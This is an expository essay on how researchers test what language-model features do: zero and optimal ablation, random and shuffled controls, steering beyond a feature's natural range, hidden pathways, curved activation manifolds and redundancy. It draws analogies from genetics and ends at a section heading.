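Suppose a neuron takes values between 9 and 11 on every ordinary input. Setting it to zero moves it by at least 9, while switching between ordinary inputs moves it by at most 2. Later layers then receive a combination of values that never occurred in training, and their output may have little to do with the information the neuron carried.

An SAE latent is different because it is zero on most tokens, but zero can still be abnormal in context. On a question with no known answer, zeroing the hedging latent leaves other signs of uncertainty in place, and those signs may never have appeared in the model without that latent also being active.

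Li and Janson, in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, divide the damage from an ablation into two parts. Deletion is the loss of the component's information about the current input. Spoofing is the effect of false information that the replacement value adds. This false information can make the model treat the input as a different one, or it can conflict with information from other components and produce incoherent activations.

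Their method, optimal ablation, replaces the component with the constant that does the least damage:

a* = the value of a that minimizes the average of L(output with the component set to a, original output)

L measures how much the two outputs differ, and the average is over inputs from the task. Li and Janson find a* by starting from the component's mean and adjusting it step by step to reduce the damage. Zero, the mean, a value from a randomly chosen input, and a* are all independent of the current input, so all four replacements delete the same information. If one does more damage than another, the excess must come from spoofing.

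The methods were compared on GPT-2 small with sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", which the model should complete with "John". The table gives results for the median component among the attention heads and MLP blocks.

| Replacement | Value | Damage from optimal ablation as a share of damage from this method |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 11.1% |
| Resampled | The component's value on a random other input | 17.7% |
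| Mean | The component's average over the task | 33.0% |
| Optimal | The least damaging constant, a* | 100% |

So for a typical component, about 89% of the damage from zeroing was spoofing. The true share may be higher, because even a* can add some false information. Replacing a component with its mean did less damage than resampling it, perhaps because a resampled value can carry information from another sentence, such as a different name. These figures come from one task in a small, old model. If a similar ratio held for the hedging latent, most of the measured drop would come from spoofing, not from losing the information the latent carries.

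### Twelve neurons with an almost constant signal

Unlike the other methods, zero ablation also removes the part of a component's output that is the same on every input. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) found a group of neurons for which removing this constant part accounted for almost all of the ablation's effect.

In the first of two experiments, Yavuz gave Qwen3-0.6B, a small model from Alibaba, ten questions about capital cities, each with two options such as "A. Paris / B. Stockholm". Yavuz measured the margin, which is the correct letter's logit minus the other letter's, and selected 12 neurons from two layers, mainly by how much zeroing them lowered it. Zeroing all 12 cut the margin by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons from the same layers had almost no effect.

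The selected neurons also passed other common checks. Their separate effects added up almost exactly to their joint effect. The pattern of effects was nearly the same when Yavuz rephrased the questions, and zeroing the same 12 neurons cut the margin by 24% on ten new questions. These results look like good evidence that the neurons help the model recall capitals.

Yavuz then replaced the neurons' values with their values from other capital questions, and the margin barely moved, whether the other question had the same correct letter or the opposite one. The neurons had nearly the same values on every question, with a typical size of 2.53 and a typical deviation from their average of 0.12. Zeroing such a neuron changes it about 21 times as much as a typical swap does. If effects are proportional to the size of the change, a swap should move the margin by only about 1%, which is consistent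 with this result.

The model's preference for the correct letter therefore depended partly on these neurons, but the experiment gave no evidence that they carried information about Paris or any other answer. They resemble Nif, whose sudden loss disrupted HVC even though the birds could later sing normally without it. The 27% drop is evidence that the model relies on the neurons' usual output, but not that they recall capitals, so whether it counts as an off-target effect depends on which of these is being claimed. The comparison with random neurons shows only that the selected neurons matter more than others, not whether they recall capitals.

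A similar test of the hedging feature would replace its value on a hedged question with its value on a question the model answers plainly. If this reduces hedging about as much as zeroing does, the difference between the two values matters. If only zeroing reduces hedging, the feature may just supply a constant background.

### Two-step questions

Yavuz's second experiment started from a demonstration by the interpretability company Goodfire. Goodfire's researchers gave Qwen3-32B a riddle about *The Lion King* whose answer is "Scar". After they removed a group of 18 neurons, the model answered "Simba". The probability of "Scar" fell to 0.24, compared with 0.91 when they removed 18 random neurons from the same layers.

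Yavuz looked for a similar effect in three smaller models rather than testing those neurons. One question was "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" To answer it, a model has to identify the main character (Simba) and then his father's killer (Scar). Yavuz selected 12 neurons and replaced their values with the ones they had when the model was asked only the first step, "Who is the main character of The Lion King?" Yavuz counted the answer as flipped if the model then scored the first token of "Simba" above that of "Scar". In the table, disjoint sets are groups of neurons that share no members and each flip the answer on their own.

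| Model | Questions flipped | Output begins with the intermediate answer | Flipped questions with disjoint sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 10 of 11 | 9 of 11 | 3 of 10 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10 of 11 | 9 of 11 | 7 of 10 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 7 of 8 |

Overwriting 12 random neurons never flipped an answer. The selected neurons, unlike those in the capitals experiment, were closely tied to particular questions. Overwriting them typically reduced the margin by 152–189% on their own question (anything above 100% is a flip), but by only 9–18% on the other questions. The effect also depended on which values replaced the originals, but values from an unrelated two-step question still cut the margin by 85–92%. Much of the effect therefore came from disrupting the correct answer and did not require information about Simba.

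Yavuz tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons. In the *Lion King* question, the smallest subset that flipped the answer had four neurons in Qwen3-1.7B, eight in Llama-3.2-1B and seven in Gemma-3-1B, so the flip didn't require all 12. For 17 of the 28 flipped questions, at least two disjoint sets of neurons could each flip the answer.

Disjoint sets of neurons are easy to explain if the neurons' effects add together. Suppose the margin is 2 and overwriting any one of six neurons lowers it by 1. Overwriting any three would then flip the answer, so two researchers could report sets with no neuron in common. A larger margin takes more neurons to overcome, which makes a second, separate set less likely. Disjoint sets existed for 13 of the 15 flipped questions with a margin below 4, but for only 4 of the 13 with a larger margin.

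Yavuz chose that cutoff after looking at some of the results, and judged the disjoint sets by logits without checking the text the models would write. The experiment also covers at most 11 questions per model, and the disjoint sets come only from the 12 neurons selected in advance. The experiment is therefore better evidence that several small sets can flip an answer than of how often this happens.

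### What random controls exclude

The most common check for off-target damage is to repeat the experiment with random neurons or a random direction. If a random edit of the same size has no effect, the size of the edit cannot explain the result. The check is worth running, because random edits are not always harmless. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), a random direction lowered the behavior under study by 6.6 percentage points at one strength and 7.8 at a higher one. The directions designed to raise or lower the behavior still did so by much larger amounts, but one random direction is weak evidence of what others would do.

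Random directions are a weak comparison, even in large numbers. The cosine between two directions is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are perpendicular. In a space with n dimensions, the cosine between a random direction and a fixed one is typically about 1/√n, or 0.014 for activations with 5,000 entries. Random directions therefore almost never resemble the feature being tested or any other feature the model uses. Comparing against them can show whether a meaningless edit would work, but not whether a different meaningful edit would.

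*When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) tested vectors intended to make a model perform a particular task. In a Llama model, the vector for the right task had an effect of 0.824, while the effects of four other directions of the same length ranged from −0.316 to 0.085. In a Qwen model, the vector for the right task had an effect of 0.544 and a random direction 0.175, so the vector would have passed if the random direction had been the only control. But three structured comparison directions had larger effects than the vector for the right task, between 0.612 and 0.665.

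Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, measured how the effect of an edit changes as its direction moves away from the intended one. They used a vector meant to make Qwen3-14B less sycophantic, meaning less inclined to agree with a user who is wrong. They scaled each comparison direction until it changed the model's predictions on unrelated prompts as much as the original vector did, because vectors of equal length can disturb a model to very different degrees.

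The sycophancy vector raised the score by 4.23. None of 320 random directions matched it, but on average they raised the score by 1.12, or 26.5% as much. Directions with a cosine similarity of about 0.3 to the vector had 73% of its effect on average, and those with a similarity of about 0.5 had 85%. These averages combine directions that the researchers built in different ways, and they come from one behavior in one layer. They still show that a vector can easily beat random directions without being the direction the model uses, since many loosely related vectors would also beat them.

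Shuffling the labels gives a stricter control. Researchers build a steering vector from pairs of examples with and without the behavior, then rebuild it after swapping the two members of randomly chosen pairs. This keeps the same data and method but breaks the link to the behavior. But a shuffled vector can end up close to the original by chance. Luo and colleagues found that a quarter of their 320 shuffled vectors had a cosine of at least 0.5 with the real vector. The four that had a larger effect than the real vector all had cosines above 0.8.

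No choice of control direction will help if the behavior is mislabeled. Luo and colleagues took 64 facts and for each wrote one prompt in which the user was wrong and one in which the user was right. They tested two models with two scores each. In all four cases, steering improved the results when the user was wrong, which is what a study of sycophancy would normally report. In three of the four, it made the results worse when the user was right. This suggests the vector made the models contradict users whether or not they were right. For the hedging feature, a similar check would count confident qualifiers such as "definitely" as well as hedges. If suppression removes both, the edit is probably removing qualifiers in general, not expressions of uncertainty specifically.

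Changing the answer format can expose a similar mistake. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) compared steering vectors with five random vectors of the same length. The average standardized effect was 4.94 with the original answers and zero with the answers reversed. The random control was equally good in both cases, but only changing the format showed that the effect depended on how the answers were encoded.

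An edit can also pass all of these comparisons between directions and still do damage. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, tested steering vectors for seven behaviors in four models against random directions, shuffled labels and random directions matched for their effect on unrelated prompts. The steering vectors shifted the probability of the target answer by 0.124 on average, while all three controls produced shifts near zero. Raj concludes that the effects are specific to the learned directions, but does not conclude that these directions are the models' only representation of the behaviors.

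Raj had also chosen the steering strengths to keep losses on three standard benchmarks within set limits. With the limit set at three percentage points, perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token, rose by an average of 6.6% on ordinary text. Accuracy on math word problems fell by an average of 10.2 percentage points, although the drop was statistically clear in only 14 of 56 cases. The comparisons between directions measured only the target behavior, so they could not have revealed this damage.

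## Does the model use the feature at its ordinary values?

A steering vector can outperform every comparison direction and still push a feature to a value it never takes in the unedited model. A feature's natural range is the set of values it takes on ordinary inputs. An edit within that range imitates a change that a different prompt could have caused, but an edit far outside it may trigger computations that play no part in the model's usual behavior.

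Suppose the hedging feature takes values f between 0 and 8, and a neuron in a later layer computes ReLU(f − 10). This neuron outputs 0 on every ordinary input. Steering the feature to 25 makes it output 15, and if the neuron raises the score for "possibly", the model hedges. The researcher can now control hedging, but through a neuron that never contributes to it on ordinary inputs. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) call such a route a hidden pathway in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, and note that some patching experiments have multiplied feature values by as much as 15.

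### How large are steering vectors?

*When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* also compares the two steering vectors described earlier with naturally occurring changes in the model's activations. One vector makes a Qwen model put verbs into the past tense, and the other makes a Llama model translate English into Spanish. Each prompt contained ten worked examples, either paired correctly or shuffled so that they no longer demonstrated the task. The natural change is the difference in activations between the two versions.

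In the table, an effect of 1 equals the gain from copying the correct prompt's activations into the shuffled run at the chosen layer and all later ones.

| Measurement | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the median natural change | 2.74 | 0.78 |
| Length of the steering vector | 210.80 | 20.22 |
| Effect of the steering vector | 0.544 | 0.824 |
| Effect of the vector at natural length | 0.007 | 0.017 |
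| Effect of copying the correct activation at one layer | 0.014 | −0.015 |

The vectors were 77 and 26 times as long as the natural change, and they had almost no effect when shortened to that length. Copying the model's own activation at that layer also had almost no effect, so the vectors did not work by recreating it. The researchers chose settings in which steering worked well and edited only the last token of the prompt. The model may therefore store the task at other tokens or build it up over several layers.

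In the same paper, a different edit did change something the model computes with. The researchers trained a model to write down its current state after each move in a puzzle. One bit of this state depended on the order of the moves. They flipped this bit in the activations without changing the written text, then checked whether the model applied the next move to the flipped value. It did in 80% of cases in one version of the puzzle and 91% in another, compared with about 2% after random edits of the same kind. Changing the next move also changed the answer as the puzzle's rules required, which would not have happened if the edit had merely pushed the model toward one answer.

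*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) proves that a steered activation has zero probability of exactly matching one that a real prompt produces. This makes the worry about unnatural activations more general. But even a tiny, harmless change to an activation would usually prevent an exact match, so the proof does not help a researcher tell harmless edits from misleading ones.

### Subtracting past zero is not a knockout

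Negative steering can also push a latent's contribution outside its natural range, since a standard SAE latent is never negative. If the hedging latent has a value of 5, subtracting 5 times its direction removes its contribution, but subtracting 20 times its direction leaves a contribution of −15. A later neuron might respond to that negative value by promoting words like "definitely". Hedging would then fall because the edit added a push toward confidence.

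Shi and colleagues describe image-generating models in which researchers tried to erase concepts by multiplying latents by negative numbers. At the median multiplier, between 44.7% and 100% of the edited activations, depending on the SAE, had lengths outside the unedited distribution.

Geneticists distinguish mutations that remove a gene's function from those that act against it. Hermann Muller sorted mutations into five classes, which the medical review *Inborn errors of immunity* still recommends for understanding what a mutation does. The third column gives the nearest equivalent of each class for a feature.

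| Muller's class | Effect on the gene's function | Nearest edit to a feature |
|---|---|---|
| Amorph | Abolishes it | Zero ablation |
| Hypomorph | Reduces it | Clamping to a lower positive value |
| Hypermorph | Increases it | Steering upward |
| Antimorph | Opposes it | Subtracting past zero |
| Neomorph | Adds a new function | Activating a hidden pathway |

An antimorph can do more harm than a missing gene. In the worm *C. elegans*, the gene *alg-1* encodes ALG-1, a protein that helps small RNA molecules switch off other genes. *Mutations in Conserved Residues of the C. elegans microRNA Argonaute ALG-1* reports on worms with one altered copy of *alg-1* and no working copy. Only 21–31% of them grew complete alae, the ridges along an adult worm's body, and the researchers concluded that one altered copy was worse than lacking the protein completely. They suggest that the altered protein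 interferes with ALG-2, a related protein that can perform some of the same functions.

The two kinds of mutation can have very different effects, as the plant gene *TSO1* shows. According to *Recessive Antimorphic Alleles Overcome Functionally Redundant Loci to Reveal TSO1 Function*, two mutations that each replace a single amino acid cause severe flower defects, while two that destroy the gene's function leave the flowers looking normal and only reduce the number of seeds. Antimorphs are still worth studying, as the paper's title suggests, because they can reveal a role that redundancy would otherwise hide.

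*Many Are My Names* (2026) makes a similar case for steering features instead of ablating them. Strongly steering one of several redundant features can produce its associated behavior, even when ablating that feature would do nothing. The paper also acknowledges that steering takes activations outside their usual distribution. Strong steering is therefore a good way to find what a feature might do, but it does not measure what the model loses without the feature.

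A partial loss can also have a larger effect than a complete one. *Tubulin-binding cofactor E-like (TBCEL), the protein product of the mulet gene* reports that in fruit flies, a partial reduction of the protein made by the *mulet* gene severely disrupts sperm development, while its complete absence causes only mild disruption.

Muller's classes describe outcomes without explaining them. *Actually, what is a gain-of-function mutation?* (Warnecke, 2026) argues that mutations labeled "gain-of-function" have little in common and that the label often misleads. The same caution applies to the edits in the table. Geneticists assign a mutation to one of Muller's classes by varying the number of normal and altered copies of the gene, and an interpretability researcher can similarly set the latent to a series of values. If hedging is still at 55% with the latent at zero and falls to 10% only at −15,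 losing the feature accounts for little of the drop.

### An "unknown entity" latent at ordinary and extreme values

In *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, Che and Li (2026) ran this kind of test on two published latents in Google's Gemma 2 2B. Ferrando and colleagues had found one latent that is more active when the model has little information about the person or thing in a question, and another that is more active when it has a lot. Steering with the first made the model decline to answer. Che and Li call this knowledge abstention. They count a response as abstention if it gives no real answer because it expresses uncertainty, claims inability, declines or rejects the question's premise.

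They first repeated the published steering on 400 questions about unknown cities, movies, basketball players and songs. They added 400 times the latent's decoder direction at every token from the end of the name to the end of the prompt. Abstention rose from 33.0% to 79.0%. The original scoring method, which searched for particular phrases, would have given 92.3% after steering.

They then edited the latent at only the last token of the name, using 400 new questions. They set it to either 15.5, near the 95th percentile of its unedited values, or 117.8, the value that the published steering reaches. No unedited value on these questions exceeded 31.7.

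| Value of the latent | Answers that abstained | Change from unedited |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited (median 4.8) | 148 of 400 (37.0%) | – |
| 15.5 | 154 of 400 (38.5%) | +1.5 points |
| 117.8 | 196 of 400 (49.0%) | +12.0 points |

The 95% interval for the smaller change runs from −1.2 to 4.2 points, so the latent may have a slight effect at ordinary values, but one far too small to explain the 46-point rise from the published steering. Setting the latent to the extreme value at one token also had a much smaller effect than the published steering, probably because the published method edits all the later tokens of the prompt too.

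The test of the "known entity" latent used a change that occurs in ordinary text. People can ask "What genre is Battlefield Play4Free?" or use the game's rarer name, "BFP4F". Over 500 such pairs, using the common name raised both the model's accuracy, by 11.2 percentage points, and the latent's value. If the higher value caused this gain, copying it from the common-name prompt into the rare-name prompt should have recovered the missing accuracy, but accuracy changed by only −0.2 points. Copying the full activation at the same layer and token raised accuracy by 10.6 points, so the useful information was present there, but not in the latent.

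These weak results might only mean that edits within the natural range are too small to change anything. To check, Che and Li found a direction for refusing instructions and set it to the average value it takes on prompts that the model refuses. This raised refusals by 29 percentage points on 100 new prompts, so an edit within the natural range can have a large effect.

### Installation, removal and downstream rescue

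Che and Li also measured how much of a natural difference in behavior a feature accounts for. They paired inputs so that one, c₁, shows more of the behavior than the other, c₀. In the abstention experiments, c₁ asks about an unknown entity and c₀ about a known one. The feature's natural values on the two inputs are Z₁ and Z₀. Y(c, Z) is the amount of the behavior when the model receives input c and the feature has value Z. The natural contrast is the average difference between the unedited inputs:

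Δ = average of Y(c₁, Z₁) − average of Y(c₀, Z₀)

Installation gives the c₀ run the feature value from c₁ and measures how much of the behavior appears:

installation = (average of Y(c₀, Z₁) − average of Y(c₀, Z₀)) / Δ

Removal gives the c₁ run the feature value from c₀ and measures how much of the behavior disappears:

removal = (average of Y(c₁, Z₁) − average of Y(c₁, Z₀)) / Δ

Downstream rescue starts with an edit to an earlier part of the model that changes both the feature and the behavior. The researcher leaves this edit in place and restores the feature's natural value later in the same run. If Y(U) is the behavior after the earlier edit and Y(U+R) is the behavior after restoration as well, then:

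rescue = (average of Y(U+R) − average of Y(U)) / (average of Y(c₁, Z₁) − average of Y(U))

Each ratio is 0 if the feature accounts for none of the difference and 1 if it accounts for all of it. For example, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B abstained on 120 of 400 questions about known entities and 299 of 400 about unknown ones, a difference of 179. Che and Li took a direction that separates the two kinds of question and copied its values from the unknown-entity prompts into the known-entity prompts. The model then abstained on 280 of the known-entity questions, so the installation ratio was (280 − 120) / 179 = 0.89.

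The table gives the results for this direction, a similar one in Gemma, the two published latents, and a set of features for subject–verb agreement.

| What the researchers edited | Installation | Removal | Rescue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement feature set | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| Llama direction | 0.89 | 0.07 | 0.26 |
| Gemma direction | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.09 |
| Gemma "unknown entity" latent | 0.12 | 0.07 | Not tested |
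| Gemma "known entity" latent | 0.05 | 0.20 | Not tested |

The agreement set contains 147 SAE features in Pythia-70M that help the model choose "is" after "The nurse" and "are" after "The nurses". All three ratios are high, so the features' ordinary values carry most of the difference between singular and plural, and the model depends on them. The test used nouns that weren't used to select the features, but it was easier than the other tests because each pair of sentences differed only in whether the subject was singular or plural. The edit covered the output of all six of the model's layers, so the result supports a claim about the whole set but provides little evidence about any single feature.

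The Llama direction behaves like an input to the OR circuit described earlier. Its ordinary values are nearly enough to produce abstention. Installing them raises abstention by 40 percentage points, but removing them lowers it by only 3. Other parts of the model may carry the same information, or later layers may make up for the loss. A researcher who ran only the suppression experiment would probably dismiss this direction.

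The Gemma direction is closer to one input to an AND circuit. Removing it eliminates 61% of the contrast, so abstention depends on it at this token. Installing it produces only 27% of the contrast, which suggests that the model also needs other information that differs between the two prompts. In the rescue test, the earlier edit stopped 22 abstentions and restoring the direction brought back 2, so most of that edit's effect did not go through the direction. A researcher who ran only the suppression experiment would find a large effect and could easily overstate how much of the behavior the direction explains.

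The published latents appear to account for little of the contrast, but these estimates are imprecise. With 148 pairs, the 95% interval for installing the "unknown entity" latent runs from −0.10 to 0.34, so installing it could have no effect or produce a third of the contrast. The single-token test on 400 questions is stronger evidence that the latent does little at ordinary values.

Every pair in the abstention experiments also involved two different entities. A known movie and an unknown one differ in more than familiarity, so a feature for familiarity alone need not account for the whole contrast. Che and Li say a weak result limits the evidence for a claim, but they don't rule out other roles for the feature.

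### How and where to write the value

More than one edit can "set the feature to 3." An SAE's encoder and decoder can use different directions for the same latent. Suppose the encoder measures only the first entry of a two-entry activation. Adding (3, 0) and adding (3, 4) both raise the encoder's reading by 3, but a later layer that uses the second entry will respond to them differently.

Che and Li compared two rules for writing values into the agreement set. The decoder update adds the requested change along each feature's decoder direction. Because the features overlap, running the encoder on the result gives slightly different values from those requested. The encoder-constrained update searches for a change that makes the encoder give almost exactly the requested values.

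The encoder-constrained update, the more exact rule, reproduced the behavior less well than the decoder update. Installation fell from 0.95 to 0.80 and rescue from 0.88 to 0.56, while removal rose slightly, from 0.95 to 0.98. Later layers never use the encoder's readings, so matching them does not guarantee a natural activation. Both rules made the model prefer the right verb in about 99% of pairs, so the difference would not appear in a score that only counted correct preferences. The average error in the size of the preference was 0.60 logits with the decoder update and 1.48 with the encoder-constrained update.

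The choice of tokens can matter even more. Che and Li used the refusal direction to compare narrow and broad edits on the same 100 prompts.

| Edit | Change in refusals |
|---|---|
| Set to its average on answered prompts, at one layer and token | −6 points |
| Set to zero, at one layer and token | −5 points |
| Removed at every layer and token | −45 points |

A model can carry the same information at many tokens, so, as *Many Are My Names* points out, when an edit removes a behavior at one position, the model can derive it again from another. A researcher who made only one of the narrow edits might therefore wrongly conclude that refusal hardly depends on this direction. Steering harder at a single token is a poor solution because it takes the feature outside its natural range. A researcher can instead edit more tokens and replace each value with one that occurs naturally at that position,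 although a broader edit is also more likely to disturb something else.

### Natural activations that lie on a curve

A straight line between two natural activations can pass through unnatural ones. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" They averaged the activations for each answer and found that the seven averages form a loop, with the days in order.

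If the days were evenly spaced around a circle, Tuesday and Friday would be about 154 degrees apart. The midpoint of the straight line between them would lie only 22% of the way from the center to the edge, far from the activation for any day.

Wurgaft and colleagues fitted a smooth curve, which they call a manifold, through the averages. They then replaced the model's activation with 50 points along the curve between each pair of answers, and with 50 points along the straight line. The model's answers moved through the days in order along the curve, but probability jumped between days that are not neighbors along the straight line. Over days, months, letters and ages, the curved paths kept the output probabilities about 2.8 times closer to those the unedited model produces than the straight paths did.

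They then worked backward, searching for activations that would make the outputs change naturally. For days of the week, the paths they found resembled the fitted curve more than a straight line did (R² of 0.77 versus 0.42). This makes it less likely that the curve is just a product of the fitting method. But the method needs a concept whose values have a known order, and researchers don't have one for most features.

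Straight-line steering can also change a second property by accident. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave a small Llama model long lists of numbers drawn from a bell-shaped distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's predictions had roughly the same average and spread as the list. The researchers then tried to move the predicted average from 300 to 500 without changing the spread. Steering along a straight line also made the predictions much more spread out, and so less certain, while steering along the curve largely preserved their spread.

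In the hedging experiment, if the model represents uncertainty along a curve, subtracting a fixed direction could change both the level of uncertainty and what the uncertainty is about. The reduction in hedges would then be only part of the effect.

### Ordinary values in combinations that never occur

An activation can be unnatural even when each feature is within its natural range. Grant and colleagues prove this with an example. Suppose the natural activations fill a disc of radius 1 centered at the origin. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are on its edge, but combining the first entry of (1, 0) with the second entry of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc. Each entry is within its natural range, but no input produces the two together.

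Patching along a single direction can also give part of an activation a value it doesn't ordinarily have. Suppose the first entry of an activation varies between inputs but has no effect on the output, while the second has a strong effect but is always 0. If a researcher copies the value along v = (0.71, 0.71) from an activation of (1, 0) into an activation of (0, 0), the result is (0.5, 0.5). The second entry is now 0.5, so the output changes through a pathway that was inactive on both inputs.

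*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) demonstrates this effect in a real model on the name-completion task described earlier. According to *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026), patching one direction in an MLP layer reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 46.7%, while patching the entire layer slightly increased it. Wu and colleagues replied that such effects can still be meaningful. The problem is thought to be less common in the residual stream, where Che and Li make their edits. They still describe a high ratio as evidence only for the features, tokens and method of writing values that they tested.

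To study edits that work through hidden pathways, Liu and Chen (2026) added artificial ones to four language models in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*. These pathways were inactive on all the test prompts, so switching them off showed which edits relied on them. On a pronoun task, two common measures of how far an edited activation lies from natural ones did worse than chance at finding these edits.

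In a better test, Liu and Chen held each later neuron within its natural range after the edit and measured how much of the model's preference for its new answer disappeared. The test detected 80–94% of the successful edits that relied on a hidden pathway when that pathway pushed individual neurons out of range. It detected at most 2.6% when every neuron stayed in range and only their combination was unnatural.

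In the original models, without artificial pathways, the test flagged no more than 0.8% of successful edits made with standard methods, including edits up to five times the average difference between the two kinds of input. This is good evidence that moderate edits rarely work by pushing later neurons outside their ordinary range, at least on simple grammar tasks in models with up to 7 billion parameters. The evidence does not cover vectors 26 or 77 times the natural change, and the test would have missed nearly all unnatural combinations of ordinary values.

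### Control without a mechanism

Editing a feature can be a useful way to control a model's behavior even when the mechanism is unknown. A developer who wants fewer invented answers about obscure movies might value an edit that raises abstention by 46 points, even if the latent does almost nothing at its ordinary values. Grant and colleagues accept that researchers can meet many practical goals by testing their edits on enough examples.

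Those examples have to resemble the situations in which people will use the model. Grant and colleagues built a small network in which an edit changes the answer from B to A by activating a unit that is silent on all natural inputs. When they added a signal representing the context, the edited network answered A if the signal was below 0.75 and C if it was above. Without the edit, the signal needed to be at least 1 to produce C. Anyone who tested the edit only with weak signals would have thought it safe. Similarly, a developer who suppresses hedging by subtracting its feature past zero could see normal answers to trivia questions but a new kind of error in a long medical conversation.

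## Is the behavior carried by one feature or by several?

Removing a feature can leave a behavior unchanged even though the feature matters. The test prompts may not have required it, or another feature may do the same work. Yeast geneticists have studied both possibilities for genes on a large scale. El-Brolosy and Stainier note in *Genetic compensation* (2017) that only 20% of yeast's protein-coding genes are essential for growth in laboratory conditions, so a cell can lose any one of the others and still grow.

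### Genes that matter only in some conditions

Since 2002, researchers have had a collection of about 5,000 yeast strains, each missing one gene. *Global analysis of the yeast knockout phenome* (Turco, Chang and colleagues, 2023) combined 14,495 experiments on this collection, drawn from 531 publications. Each experiment, or screen, compared many strains on one trait, most often growth. The growth screens covered 7,536 environments, nearly all involving a chemical.

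Turco and colleagues put all the results on a common scale, where 0 is the most typical strain in a screen and anything more than 3 standard deviations away is a strong phenotype. Nearly every gene had a strong phenotype in at least one screen, but the median gene had one in only 0.6% of screens. If the screens were independent, 100 chosen at random would still have a 55% chance of showing no strong phenotype for that gene.

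The "virtually every gene" result is weaker than it sounds, because if the values followed a normal distribution, chance alone would put 0.27% of them beyond 3 standard deviations, or about 39 screens per gene. One strong result is therefore weak evidence unless it recurs, though many do. In eight independent screens for strains that cannot grow on glycerol, an average of 71% of the strains identified in any one screen appeared in at least five of the eight.

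The genes for making the amino acid tryptophan are a more convincing example. Cells that lack one of these genes cannot grow when tryptophan is scarce in their surroundings. They also grow poorly in the cold, under high pressure and in the presence of many chemicals. These mutants and those that cannot make a precursor of tryptophan are, between them, sensitive to 1,138 compounds. On average, the tryptophan genes have a strong phenotype in 12.5% of screens, about seven times the average for all genes.

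Whether a tryptophan gene is dispensable depends on the conditions. Similarly, calling a feature dispensable means only that it is dispensable on the inputs tested.

### Two harmless deletions that kill together

A gene can also seem dispensable because another gene compensates for its loss. Turco and colleagues compared the 10% of genes with the most phenotypes to the 10% with the fewest. The genes with the most phenotypes had 2.9 times the odds of having no paralog, or related duplicate.

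Sometimes a cell survives the loss of gene A and the loss of gene B, but dies if it loses both. Geneticists call this synthetic lethality. It is the extreme case of a genetic interaction, which they often measure by comparing the double mutant's growth with the product of the two single mutants' growth:

interaction = W(AB) − W(A) × W(B)

W is a strain's growth rate as a share of the normal rate. If the single mutants grow at 0.98 and 0.95, the double mutant should grow at about 0.93. The interaction is the observed rate minus this expected rate, so it is −0.53 if the double mutant grows at 0.40 and −0.93 if it dies. *Phenomics approaches to understand genetic networks and gene function in yeast* (Yeung, Sahin and Andrews, 2022) reviews screens for such interactions, including some that examine the internal structure of cells as well as their growth.

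The usual explanation of synthetic lethality is that A and B belong to two pathways that can each meet the same need, like the inputs to an OR circuit. *Chemical-genetic profile analysis of five inhibitory compounds in yeast* describes how a chemical, rather than a second mutation, can block the second pathway and cause a "double hit" in a strain that has already lost the first.

Tryptophan appears to work this way. A yeast cell can make tryptophan or take it in from outside. Deleting a gene for making it leaves the cell dependent on uptake, which cold and high pressure both reduce. Turco and colleagues think that many of the 1,138 chemicals also interfere with the uptake or use of tryptophan. Changing the conditions can therefore have the same effect as removing a second gene. An interpretability researcher could likewise look for hidden backups of a feature by changing the prompts, without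 guessing which other feature to suppress.

A harmless single deletion does not prove that both routes were working beforehand, since the loss itself can trigger changes elsewhere in the cell.

### Redundant, distributed or jointly required

Two features are redundant if each is enough to support the behavior on its own. A representation is distributed if each feature holds only part of what the behavior needs. Suppression affects redundant features and distributed representations differently.

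Suppose three latents support hedging, and the unedited model hedges in 60% of its answers. The table shows how often it would hedge if a researcher removed one, two or all three latents.

| How the latents support hedging | None removed | One removed | Two removed | All removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redundant: any one is enough | 60% | 60% | 60% | 0% |
| Distributed: each adds a third | 60% | 40% | 20% | 0% |
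| Jointly required: all three are needed | 60% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Removing all three gives the same result in every row, so it cannot distinguish them.

Researchers can combine single and joint removals in a ratio:

ratio = effect of removing all the features together / sum of the effects of removing each alone

For the distributed latents, the ratio is 60 / (20 + 20 + 20) = 1. For the jointly required latents, it is 60 / (60 + 60 + 60) = 0.33. For the redundant latents, suppressing any one alone has no effect, so the ratio has no finite value. In practice, redundancy is usually only partial, which gives a ratio above 1.

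The ratio also depends on how the researcher scores the behavior. In the earlier example, where two neurons each add 6 to the logit difference between a hedged and an unhedged answer, the ratio is about 10 when computed from probabilities, which makes the neurons look redundant. Latents with additive effects can also look jointly required. Suppose the logit difference is 1 and three latents each contribute 2 to it. Removing one latent lowers the probability of hedging from 73.1% to 26.9%, and removing all three lowers it to 0.7%, so the ratio is 0.52. When computed from logits, the ratio is 1 in both examples.

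Additive contributions could also explain Yavuz's disjoint sets of neurons. They are common enough that researchers should rule them out before calling features redundant. Sharma (2026), in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, reports that an aircraft image classifier often spread the information relevant to a prediction over several latents.

Steering features upward also does not settle whether one feature or several carry the behavior. *Many Are My Names* describes four features in an early layer of Google's Gemma 3 4B. Strongly steering any one of them makes the model drop the character it is playing and comment as an AI assistant. The four might be redundant, but a feature that normally supplies only part of a signal could also have this effect if steered strongly enough.

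### Less than additive effects in Geneformer

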